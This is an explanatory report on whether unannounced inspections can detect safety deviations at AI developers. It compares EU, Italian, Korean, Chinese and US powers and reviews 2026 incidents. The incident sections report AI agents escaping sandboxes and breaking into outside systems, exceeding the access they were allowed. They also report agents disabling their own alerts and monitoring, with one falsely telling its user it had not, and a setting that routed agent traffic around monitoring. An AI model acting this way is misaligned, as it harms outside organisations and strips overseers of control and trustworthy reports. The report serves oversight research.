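# Unannounced inspection of AI developers: does it detect real safety deviations or lead companies to polish their records?

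## What is an unannounced inspection, and what could it find at an AI developer?

In an unannounced inspection, a public authority visits a company or checks its systems without advance notice. Officials who oversee food, medicines and nuclear material routinely use such inspections because they reason that a company without time to prepare will show them its ordinary practice.

The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, work under safety rules set by law, above all the European Union's AI Act, and by their own safety frameworks. A safety framework is a published document that sets out which tests and safeguards a model needs before the developer trains it further, uses it or releases it. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) report in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that twelve companies had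 published one by May 2025, and that outsiders, and often a company's own board, cannot tell whether the company follows its framework. An unannounced inspection is one way to find out, but inspectors see a company's records far more easily than its conduct, and a company can improve its records without changing its conduct.

### Kinds of scrutiny, and the warning each gives

The OECD's *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections* (2014), a guide for governments, defines an inspection as any visit or check that authorised officials make on products, premises, activities or documents. This includes searching server logs as well as visiting offices. An audit is defined more by its method. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and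 claims, so that others can rely on the claims or know that the organisation meets a standard. The paper envisages private bodies, rather than officials, as the auditors.

A model evaluation tests the model itself, for example whether it can help someone build a weapon or whether it deceives its users. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the EU's voluntary rulebook for providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can serve many tasks, such as those behind chatbots), accept that such evaluations belong in every stage of a model's life. But an evaluation does not show whether the company followed its rules, since a model can turn out harmless even if its developer skipped a required test. Homewood and colleagues separate compliance (the company does what its framework requires) from adequacy (the framework is good enough to manage the risk). An inspection mainly checks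 compliance, so a company could pass one by fully following a weak framework and still build a dangerous model.

Supervision is ongoing. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* uses the word for an arrangement in which governments give regulatory staff both powers to gather information and wide discretion in using them. Under continuous supervision, staff follow a company's work as it happens, sometimes from inside its offices.

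The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, sets out in its 2022 glossary how much notice different inspections require. Before a routine inspection under its standard agreement, the agency must give the state a week's notice, or 24 hours if the facility handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent. A short-notice inspection comes with less notice than that. Under a separate procedure, inspectors already at a site can ask to see another place on it with as little as two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. Before an unannounced inspection, the agency tells the state nothing until the inspectors arrive. Under continuous inspection, inspectors witness key operations and collect data as the work goes on, so notice periods do not apply.

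Random inspections are not always unannounced, though people often confuse the two. An authority can draw its dates by lot and then publish them. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulates companies that game their auditors and includes such a schedule. The auditor checks four of twelve rounds, picked pseudo-randomly, and in the main runs the company knows which four.

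An unannounced inspection is never a complete surprise. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a study of evaluators with employee-like access to a developer, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out that the developer may need time to vet visitors, issue them secure devices and arrange supervision, and may even have to pause a large training run. In the spot checks they describe, the developer knows that a visit could come within an agreed period but doesn't know the date.

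Three instruments give an authority a view of a developer with little or no warning. One is the surprise visit, in person or through remote access to the company's systems. Another is the short-notice document check, a demand for specified records within hours or days, too soon for the company to rebuild them at leisure. The third is the complaint channel, by which staff, users or other companies report a suspected breach. A complaint is not itself an inspection, but it can start one, and it may come from somebody who saw the conduct at first hand. (The amended AI Act, in the text of the Council of the EU (2026), provides for on-site and remote inspections, information requests and action on complaints in the case of certain AI systems.)

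Homewood and colleagues divide what a reviewer can examine into four layers: how the company intends to govern itself, as shown in organisation charts; how it turns those intentions into procedures, as shown in internal reports; how staff carry out the procedures, as described in interviews; and the technical layer of codebases and monitoring systems. A document check mostly covers the charts and reports. During a visit, inspectors can also interview staff and examine the technical systems, if they have the skills to do so.

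### What counts as a deviation

A deviation is a gap between what a law or the developer's own safety framework requires and what the developer did. An inspector can identify one only if the requirement is precise enough to show whether it was broken. The AI Act contains some requirements of this kind. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for providers of the most advanced models: to evaluate them, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to track and report serious incidents, and to keep the models secure. Companies' own wording can be looser. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's framework, which provides for evaluations by external parties "as appropriate", and OpenAI's, which provides for independent ones "when available and feasible". Under that wording, an inspector who found that no outsider had tested a model would not have found a clear breach.

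Take four deviations that an inspector might hope to catch:

- A developer lets its staff use a new model before running a test that its framework requires for internal deployment, meaning use inside the company. EU paperwork may not expose this in time. As the law firm BCLP explains, signatories of the Code owe the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the Act against these providers, a report on a model's risks before they place it on the market. Staff may have been using the model for months by then.
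- An engineer switches off a safeguard, say the monitor that watches what AI agents do on the company's systems, in order to finish a job, and nobody turns it back on.
- A serious incident goes unreported. BCLP gives the time limits as two days where a model has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.
- A training run uses more computing power than the developer declared. Brundage and colleagues give a training-compute figure as their example of a specific claim that a third party could verify as true or false.

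An inspector's view of any of these depends on what the company wrote down. The cases in the table are invented, but none is unusual.

| Deviation | Recorded | Never recorded | Falsely recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test skipped before internal deployment | The launch checklist has a blank where the result belongs | Staff began using the model informally, without a checklist | The test report carries a date earlier than the real one |
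| Safeguard switched off | The configuration history shows the change and who made it | The monitor never covered that system, so no change and no alert exist | Someone edited the history afterwards |
| Incident not reported | An internal ticket describes the breach, and no report went to the authority | Staff settled the matter in conversation | The ticket describes the breach as a routine fault |
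| Training run larger than declared | Job logs add up to more than the declared figure | Part of the run took place on machines that keep no logs | The logs assign part of the run to another project |

A recorded deviation is easier to detect because evidence of it exists. The inspector has to know what to ask for and get it before anyone removes it, and short notice helps by leaving less time for removal.

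If nobody recorded a deviation, documents can show at most that a record is missing, which is informative only if a rule required the company to keep it. The inspector has to test the system, question the people who run it or hear from someone who was there. Charnock and colleagues describe a real gap that leaves little trace on paper. At Anthropic, an evaluator from the research organisation METR found that changing a single setting relabelled an AI agent's traffic and routed it around the monitoring altogether, so the monitor's logs would have had no entry for it.

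Falsely recorded deviations are worse still, because the file looks just like an honest company's, so the inspector needs other evidence to compare it with. The IAEA calls a mismatch a discrepancy, which it defines to include inconsistencies within the operator's own records, between those records and the state's reports, and between the documents and what inspectors observe or their seals and cameras show. Only the last comparison uses evidence from outside the documents. Even then, a discrepancy is a lead and may have an innocent cause.

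Surprise does little to expose a company that falsifies its records as it goes along, because the false records are always ready. The IAEA partly addresses this problem at plants that make nuclear fuel. Operators submit their operating data to a "mailbox" in near real time, and inspectors come at random and at short notice, so operators commit to their figures before they know whether anyone will check them against the material in the plant. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers, with only the highest allowing an auditor to rule out significant deception by the company. They judged in January 2026 that neither of the top two levels was yet feasible.

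### Five responses to inspection

Suppose a developer has been letting staff use new models before the required test, and hears that inspectors may come. It could start running the test on time permanently, which is real correction. It could run the test on time only while it expects inspectors, which is temporary compliance. It could gather its existing reports into one folder and fix the misspelt model names, which is harmless tidying. It could hand over the reports for three models it tested and not mention a fourth that it didn't, which is selective presentation. Or it could write a report for the fourth and backdate it to last spring, which is forgery.

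Only selective presentation and forgery count as record gaming, because only they make the records look more compliant than the practice. Tidying makes a file easier to read without changing its accuracy. Real correction improves the file by improving the practice, so better paperwork alone is not evidence of gaming. Tidying and forgery can differ only in the date on a document. A manager who writes up the reasons for an old decision is tidying if the note carries the date it was written, but forging if it is backdated to the day of the decision.

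Temporary compliance is an awkward case because the records contain nothing false and the staff did run the tests. The inspector's mistake is to assume the other months were the same. This is still a failure of inspection, but the remedy is return visits on dates the company cannot guess, whereas gaming calls for evidence from outside the records.

The same observation can fit several of these responses. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they anticipated an audit, and count this as a benefit of outside review. It may be one, but both real correction and temporary compliance would produce that improvement. Charnock and colleagues warn that a predictable schedule gives a developer time to curate documents, which would be selective presentation, or to influence how staff behave, which would be temporary compliance. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits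 against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) lists cases in which the data or models that providers eventually shared contained errors or did not match what users experienced. An outsider who notices such a mismatch cannot always tell whether it was deliberate.

An unannounced inspection leaves a company no time between warning and visit to prepare or change its records. Surprise therefore adds little where the company could not have altered the evidence anyway, a limit that Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, or where it had altered the evidence long before.

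### What would show that inspection works

Two kinds of evidence would show that an inspection did more than lead a company to polish its records. The first is a deviation confirmed by a source independent of those records, such as a direct test of the system, a witness, or the logs of a cloud provider or of another company whose servers an AI agent reached. Some of these sources are more independent than others. Homewood and colleagues note that employees may censor themselves in front of reviewers, and a witness interviewed with their manager present is not much better evidence than the company's records. The second is conduct that stays better after the inspectors leave. To establish this, somebody has to check again months later, preferably looking at something the company does not prepare for inspectors, and estimate how the company would have behaved without the visit. The OECD concedes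 that this is hard because many other factors, often more important ones, affect the outcomes inspectors care about, but it still regards tracking those outcomes as crucial.

The number of violations found is the figure inspectorates have most readily available, but it doesn't show whether inspections detect real deviations or lead companies to polish their records. The number of true findings is roughly the number of deviations multiplied by the share that inspectors detect. If a developer has 40 deviations in a year and inspectors detect a quarter of them, they report 10. If they report 5 the next year, the developer may have halved its deviations to 20, or it may have kept all 40 and learned to hide them better, so that inspectors now detect only an eighth. The count also gives a missing signature the same weight as a disabled safeguard, unless someone sorts the findings by severity.

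The OECD advises governments to track violations and penalties to describe what an agency does, but never to use them as performance indicators. An agency can change these numbers by changing its enforcement policy, and if it targets likely offenders well, non-compliance will look more common than it is. The OECD's guide instead recommends data collected by someone other than the inspectorate and, every few years, a random and statistically representative survey of businesses as a check. Such a survey is better suited to restaurants than to AI developers, because there may be only a dozen or so developers that matter. For them, the sample would probably have to consist of models, training runs or days of operation, drawn at random within each company.

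## Which authorities can inspect an AI developer without notice?

An authority needs a legal right of access to sample a developer's training runs or visit unannounced. The European Union's AI Office has this right and may use it without warning, but only for AI systems such as chatbots, not for the general-purpose models they run on. Italy has reportedly given its cybersecurity agency a similar power. South Korean officials can also enter an AI company's offices, normally after giving written notice. American laws rely on reports and audits. There is no public record of a regulator making a surprise visit to an AI developer to check whether it follows safety rules.

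### How the AI Office could arrive unannounced

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, added Article 75a to the AI Act. The article lets the AI Office carry out "all necessary remote or on-site inspections" but does not contain the word "unannounced" (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, official text reprinted by the Future of Life Institute).

The AI Office can inspect without notice, but the AI Act grants this power only through a cross-reference. Article 75a of the Act draws on Article 14(4), points (d) and (e), of Regulation 2019/1020, an older EU law on checking products. In the version on EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's legal database, point (d) is "the power to carry out unannounced on-site inspections and physical checks of products". Point (e) is a power to enter premises that a company uses for its business, to find breaches and obtain evidence.

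Suppose the office suspects that a company's chatbot breaks one of the Act's prohibitions. A visit would run roughly like this:

1. The office decides to inspect. It may act on its own initiative or after a complaint, and it doesn't have to open a formal investigation first.
2. It informs the market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products against EU rules) in the country where the company or its legal representative is based.
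3. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the office applies for it. It may also apply as a precaution.
4. Officials arrive and tell the company what they are investigating and why, which fines it faces, and that it can challenge the decision at the Court of Justice of the EU.
5. If the company obstructs them, the national authority has to help, with the police if necessary.

Once inside, officials may examine and copy books and data on any medium, ask staff for explanations and record the answers. They may also seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires, which prevents anyone from altering paper files overnight. Seals don't protect logs on remote servers, but the office can separately order a company to retain the data and documents it needs.

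The office can impose a periodic penalty of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover for each day that it refuses to submit to an inspection. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or about €82 million over a month. The company can also face a separate fine for defying the decision.

A company might still learn of a visit in advance. The office has to notify the company when it opens a formal investigation, so if it wants the visit to be a surprise, it should inspect before opening one, which Article 75a allows. More people also learn the date through the advance notice to the national authority and the application to a judge.

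The right to be heard is a more serious difficulty. The Omnibus applies Article 18 of the older regulation to the AI Office "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes). Article 18 gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority takes any "measure, decision or order", except in urgent cases. If a decision to inspect counts as one of these, the company would get at least two weeks' warning. I don't expect that reading to prevail, because it would make the word "unannounced" in the same regulation almost meaningless.

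The hearing more plausibly applies to decisions such as a recall, and the urgency exception would let the AI Office inspect first and hear the company later. But the office has not yet tested this.

### Where the power stops

Officials may enter only premises in the Union. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and their European branches may have more lawyers and sales staff than engineers who run training. Mistral, which is based in Paris, is far more exposed to inspection than its American rivals. Remote inspection could narrow the gap, as could the right to examine data on any medium. But Article 75a doesn't make clear whether that right covers data on a server in California that staff can read from Dublin.

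The Omnibus is officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Under its recitals (the explanatory preamble), where the Omnibus specifies a power for the AI Office, the office may not avoid the conditions on that power by relying on a related general power in the older regulation.

National courts are a weaker constraint. They check that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and they may ask why the office suspects a breach and how serious the breach would be. They may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand the office's file. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the inspection decision is legal.

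The subject matter is a much tighter limit. Article 75a supports the office's supervision of the AI systems listed in Article 75(1), which fall into two groups. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model made by the same company or corporate group, such as ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own models. The second is systems that are, or form part of, the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU has designated. A recruitment tool that a small firm builds on OpenAI's model belongs to neither group, so national authorities supervise it. The first group has exceptions, including certain systems for critical infrastructure, the police, border control, banks and courts.

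Inspectors in late 2026 would have few of the Act's duties to check, even for ChatGPT. The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, leaving mainly the prohibitions and the transparency rules. The Act's safety duties for the most advanced models fall on those models' providers. If a developer skipped a test before letting its staff use a new model, that would therefore be a poor ground for a visit under Article 75a.

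Authorities can also test a product without visiting the company. Article 14(4)(j) of the older regulation lets them acquire product samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, and Article 75a gives the AI Office all the powers in Article 14(4). For a chatbot, this would presumably mean opening an account under another name and testing the service that ordinary customers get. The company could not prepare for that test, but authorities would learn nothing from it about how the company trains its models or uses them internally.

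### General-purpose models: questions and tests, but no visits

For models, the AI Office works under two other articles. *Article 91*, as published by the European Commission, lets the office request the documentation that a provider must keep, or any other information necessary to assess compliance. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before sending it, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

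*Article 92*, on the same European Commission site, allows the office to evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, where the member states sit. The office can do this only if the answers under Article 91 were insufficient to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through programming interfaces or source code. Neither article grants a power to enter premises.

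The EU's implementing rules don't add a power to inspect without notice, as they have no provision on visits or on notice of them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission evaluates AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) dates the regulation as in force from 10 August. The Commission may demand access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the provider's own employees can reach. It names the technical means and the time limit in its decision.

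| | AI systems listed in Article 75(1) | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to premises | Yes, within the EU and without notice | No |
| Information | Simple request, or a binding decision | Request that the provider has to answer |
| Technical access | Access to the system, on site or remotely | Up to employee level, including weights and source code |
| Warning to the company | None required before an inspection | Written request with a deadline |
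| Highest fine for a misleading reply | €7.5 million or 1 percent of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover |

A model evaluation could still come at short notice, because the implementing regulation sets no minimum period. However, the notice period starts on the next working day, the Commission must take account of the company's interests, and the provider can ask for an extension. The Commission can also preserve some surprise during the evaluation by requiring the provider to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation. The company would then know that evaluators were in the system but not what they were looking at, which would make it harder to fix problems before the evaluators find them.

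Inspectors who enter a developer's office for a genuine check of its chatbot might also lawfully collect evidence about the model, such as a missing model evaluation. Article 75a restricts the information they collect to "the purpose of this Regulation", and the same regulation contains the duties on models. However, the developer would surely go to court if the chatbot looked like a pretext.

### The first requests for information

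The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026 and used them that month to request information by letter. Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, dates the first requests to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is probably more accurate, since his firm represents model providers. The later date, a Saturday, may reflect the announcement. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported on 1 September that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had posted about the requests on LinkedIn over the weekend.

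More than thirty companies received requests, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among them. According to Mondaq, one set of safety questions covered how providers secure their models, whether outsiders evaluate them, and how providers monitor the models' use once they are on the market. The other set went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and it also covered copyright.

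Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, Article 75a lets a company decline to answer such a request, but any answer it gives must not mislead. Article 91 does not let model providers decline, and Mondaq lists ignoring a request among the grounds for a fine. If the letters were sent under Article 91, as their recipients suggest, the title understated the obligation to answer.

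A company that defies an inspection of its AI system risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, while one that sends a misleading reply about the same system risks up to €7.5 million or 1 percent. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fines are €600 million and €200 million. On these fines alone, a company with something to hide would do better to hand over a doctored file than to refuse the inspection. For AI models, both offences carry the higher maximum, so the fines don't create this incentive.

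By October the safety questions had narrowed to particular companies. Euronews reported that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests that summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) repeats that report without independently verifying it. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the office had found insufficient. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on such incidents. Virkkunen told the panel that the requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

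The companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* partly agreed, saying the Commission will not apply the rules during testing unless the model gets out and affects the EU market. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier was more assertive in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, saying the law applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the internal market. In the same article, four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, warned that current rules leave out the research, testing and development phase.

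Under either of the Commission's versions, its authority over a model in testing begins only after something has gone wrong outside the laboratory. By then the victim may well have noticed, so a surprise visit would help inspectors establish how the failure happened rather than discover it.

Staffing limits the office too. The New Indian Express reports that it has around 125 employees. Agence Europe reported 140 before the enforcement powers took effect, of whom 40 worked on AI safety. Those 40 people would have to read the replies and follow and evaluate new models, and a serious on-site inspection could occupy several of them for weeks. Benifei considers the staffing nowhere near enough, and the Omnibus directs the Commission to provide sufficient permanent staff with technical expertise. Access can also depend on the US government. After US export control orders, the EU waited months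 to test Anthropic's Mythos model.

Nothing made public by early December suggested that an inspection visit had taken place. The known enforcement consisted of conversations and requests. A request is a preliminary step that need not lead to a formal investigation.

### Italy's cybersecurity agency

Italy's second law implementing the AI Act makes the National Cybersecurity Agency the central enforcer and lets it inspect without notice. Legal 500's *Diritto Intelligente* (2026), a legal practitioner's commentary, reports that the law appeared in the country's Official Journal on 8 October 2026.

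Regulation 2019/1020 already lists unannounced inspections among the powers of market surveillance authorities. The choice of agency may matter more than the power itself, because the agency also enforces NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law, and receives incident notifications under it. The commentary points out that a company's earlier registration may not match its AI file. An inspector who holds both can compare them, and the company wrote the registration before it had any reason to tailor it to the AI rules.

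The agency has little power over the largest developers. The AI Office alone supervises the systems in Article 75(1), so Italian inspectors cannot act on their own authority under the AI Act to check OpenAI as the provider of ChatGPT. They can inspect other companies that use ChatGPT and firms that build systems on another company's model. They could also inspect a developer's Italian office at the AI Office's request, since Article 75a lets national authorities inspect on its behalf.

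According to the commentary, most models used in Italy come from abroad, and the local entity often holds the least documentation. It also reports, from one practitioner's experience, that the outcome of data protection and cybersecurity inspections tends to depend on local records that nobody kept up to date. This impression comes from neighbouring fields, but it suggests that a surprise visit to a branch office would be more likely to catch neglected paperwork than a safety test skipped at headquarters.

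### South Korea, China and the United States

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to the European arrangement. Article 40 lets the Minister of Science and ICT demand materials from an AI company and send officials into its offices to examine books and documents, on suspicion of a breach or after a complaint. The country's general law on administrative investigations normally requires advance written notice, with an exception where notice could lead the company to destroy evidence. Officials could therefore make a surprise visit, but they would have to justify it.

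China's 2023 interim measures for generative AI services give regulators broad power to supervise and inspect. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate, explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work, and provide technical help. It neither requires advance notice nor expressly waives it. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude development work not offered to the public there, so internal deployment is largely exempt, just as testing may be exempt from the rules in Europe.

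The American state laws work through disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither relies on unannounced visits by officials. Illinois' SB 315 adds an annual audit, which gives outsiders a closer view of a company's actual practice, but the company knows the schedule. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that signed it could still refuse to admit an inspector.

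## How have safety deviations at AI developers come to light so far?

Companies' own reviews have uncovered more of the publicly known safety deviations at AI developers than any other route, and inspectors have uncovered none. But two of the most serious discoveries came from reviews that began only after an outside company, Hugging Face, caught an intruder on its servers.

### How one victim's discovery led to others

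In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. AI agents running on those models escaped an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the main attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face stopped the attack and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July about activity inside OpenAI's own network. Staff connected this activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

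Accounts of how OpenAI found out differ. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally, but that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped it. Drawing on a conference talk that OpenAI gave in August, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, heard that they had already been revoked, and so learned that its own agents were responsible. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a lawsuit filed in November, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In all three accounts, Hugging Face noticed the attack on its servers first.

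Some OpenAI employees saw part of the problem about eight weeks before the public heard of it. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these observations were and let the tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

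OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had identified three organisations whose systems its models had entered. The earliest intrusion was in April. Anthropic contacted the organisations on 27 July and disclosed the intrusions publicly on 30 July. Two of the three had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that machines meant to be offline had an internet connection. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm running the tests, had known this.

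Incidents in Irregular's tests involved other developers too. In a notice on evaluations by outside firms, OpenAI describes a similar accident in which one of its models broke into a website. Irregular investigated, paused the evaluations and told OpenAI of related incidents involving other companies in the same test environment.

The Medicare case took much longer to reach the people affected. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and retrieved non-public data. The portal held aggregate figures, not patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on papers tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of runs. On 10 September the company emailed a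 mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Officials opened the message about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach a week after that.

OpenAI took about a month to warn the victim, compared with three days for Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and didn't mention the breach, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach himself. He wants investigators to establish why the government's own systems failed to detect it, according to Jose and Thomas's *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (2026).

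Less is public about Meta and Google. Meta disclosed in August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into computer systems during an evaluation. Mynavi News reports that these systems were Meta's own, but Jose and Thomas list Meta among the companies whose agents had accessed external systems. Google confirmed on 18 September, after a press report, that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during safety tests in May.

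In another case, OpenAI may have known what its agents were doing and kept quiet. The agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had been almost unused for a decade. Fortune (2026) reports that moderators began deleting the pages in June. It also reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site, which led outside researchers to infer that employees had probably found out and shut the agents down. The researchers published their findings on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026).

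### When developers break their own rules

An AI agent that breaks into someone else's server may leave traces there, but when a developer breaks its own training rules, the evidence is usually only in its own systems, so the public depends on the developer to report it.

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI reported that in some training runs it had accidentally rewarded models partly on their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Company policy prohibited this. Developers read that reasoning to spot misconduct, and a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to make it less revealing. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a secondhand summary on a community site, lists versions from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 among those affected, so the error had persisted through several releases. According to the same summary, OpenAI found no clear signs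 of damage and asked three outside organisations to check its analysis.

Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that in October the agents switched off security alerts during one internal coding task and removed a monitoring system during another. OpenAI published both cases on 20 October. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, notes that OpenAI listed no outside party as affected, so no victim could have reported the incidents.

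Outside evaluators have also found weaknesses of this kind when a developer let them in. The METR evaluator who found that one setting could route an agent around Anthropic's monitoring spent three weeks attacking those systems in March 2026, and Charnock and colleagues report several previously unknown vulnerabilities. But a weak monitor isn't necessarily a deviation if the framework didn't require a stronger one.

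Since January 2026, breaking a safety commitment can also violate California law. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* explains that the law requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

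California's definition of a critical incident is narrow. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarizes it as covering a loss of control that results in death or bodily injury. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face or Medicare cases, so OpenAI may not have had to report either one to California. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert safety controls. The October cases come closer to that, because one of the agents falsely told its user that it hadn't disabled the monitoring.

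California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the company failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a company spokesman says the suit appears to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

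California's officials began investigating only after the attack had been disclosed. They announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). They sued on 16 November. A coalition of state attorneys general had also demanded answers in August. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model behind the attack as one that OpenAI had released. OpenAI says the model was an internal prototype never meant for release, so some officials on the case seem to have misunderstood a basic fact about it.

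### The cases compared

The table counts each disclosure as one case, however many organisations it affected. Each delay is the time between the event and when the public or officials first learned of it.

| What happened | Who noticed | Delay before authorities or the public knew | Rule or commitment broken? | Could a surprise visit have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face | 5 days for the attack, 10 for OpenAI's role | California alleges breaches of OpenAI's own policies | The early signs, from late May; the attack itself only by luck |
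| An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI, in a retrospective review | 84 days for the government, 97 for the public | Possibly criminal law; a government task force is examining this | Yes, from about 12 August, when OpenAI had a written record |
| Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems, from April | Anthropic, in a review after OpenAI's announcement | Three to four months for the earliest | The tests lacked Anthropic's standard safeguards | Only by testing the connection or searching the test transcripts |
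| An OpenAI model broke into a website during Irregular's tests | Irregular, by OpenAI's account | Unclear | The test machines should have been offline | As in Anthropic's case, but at Irregular |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into systems during an evaluation, disclosed in August | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, May | Unclear | About four months | The access was unauthorised | Perhaps, from the test logs |
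| OpenAI agents filled a German wiki with posts, by June | The wiki's moderators, then outside researchers | More than two months | No clear duty to disclose | Perhaps, if employees knew |
| Agents could bypass Anthropic's monitoring, March | METR, an outside evaluator | Unclear | Not necessarily | Only by hands-on testing |
| OpenAI rewarded models on their reasoning, disclosed 7 May | OpenAI | Several model releases | Yes, OpenAI's own policy | Yes, if the inspector could read training code |
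| OpenAI agents disabled alerts and monitoring, 3 and 6 October | OpenAI | 17 and 14 days | Possibly SB 53 | Yes, from records of software changes |

Often one party noticed a deviation and another published it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI noticed the deviation and the Australian government, which was the victim, published it.

| Route | First noticed | Made public |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own review | 4 | 5 |
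| Outside victim | 2 | 2 |
| Outside evaluator or researcher | 2 | 2 |
| Journalist | 0 | 1 |
| Employee who went outside the company | 0 | 0 |
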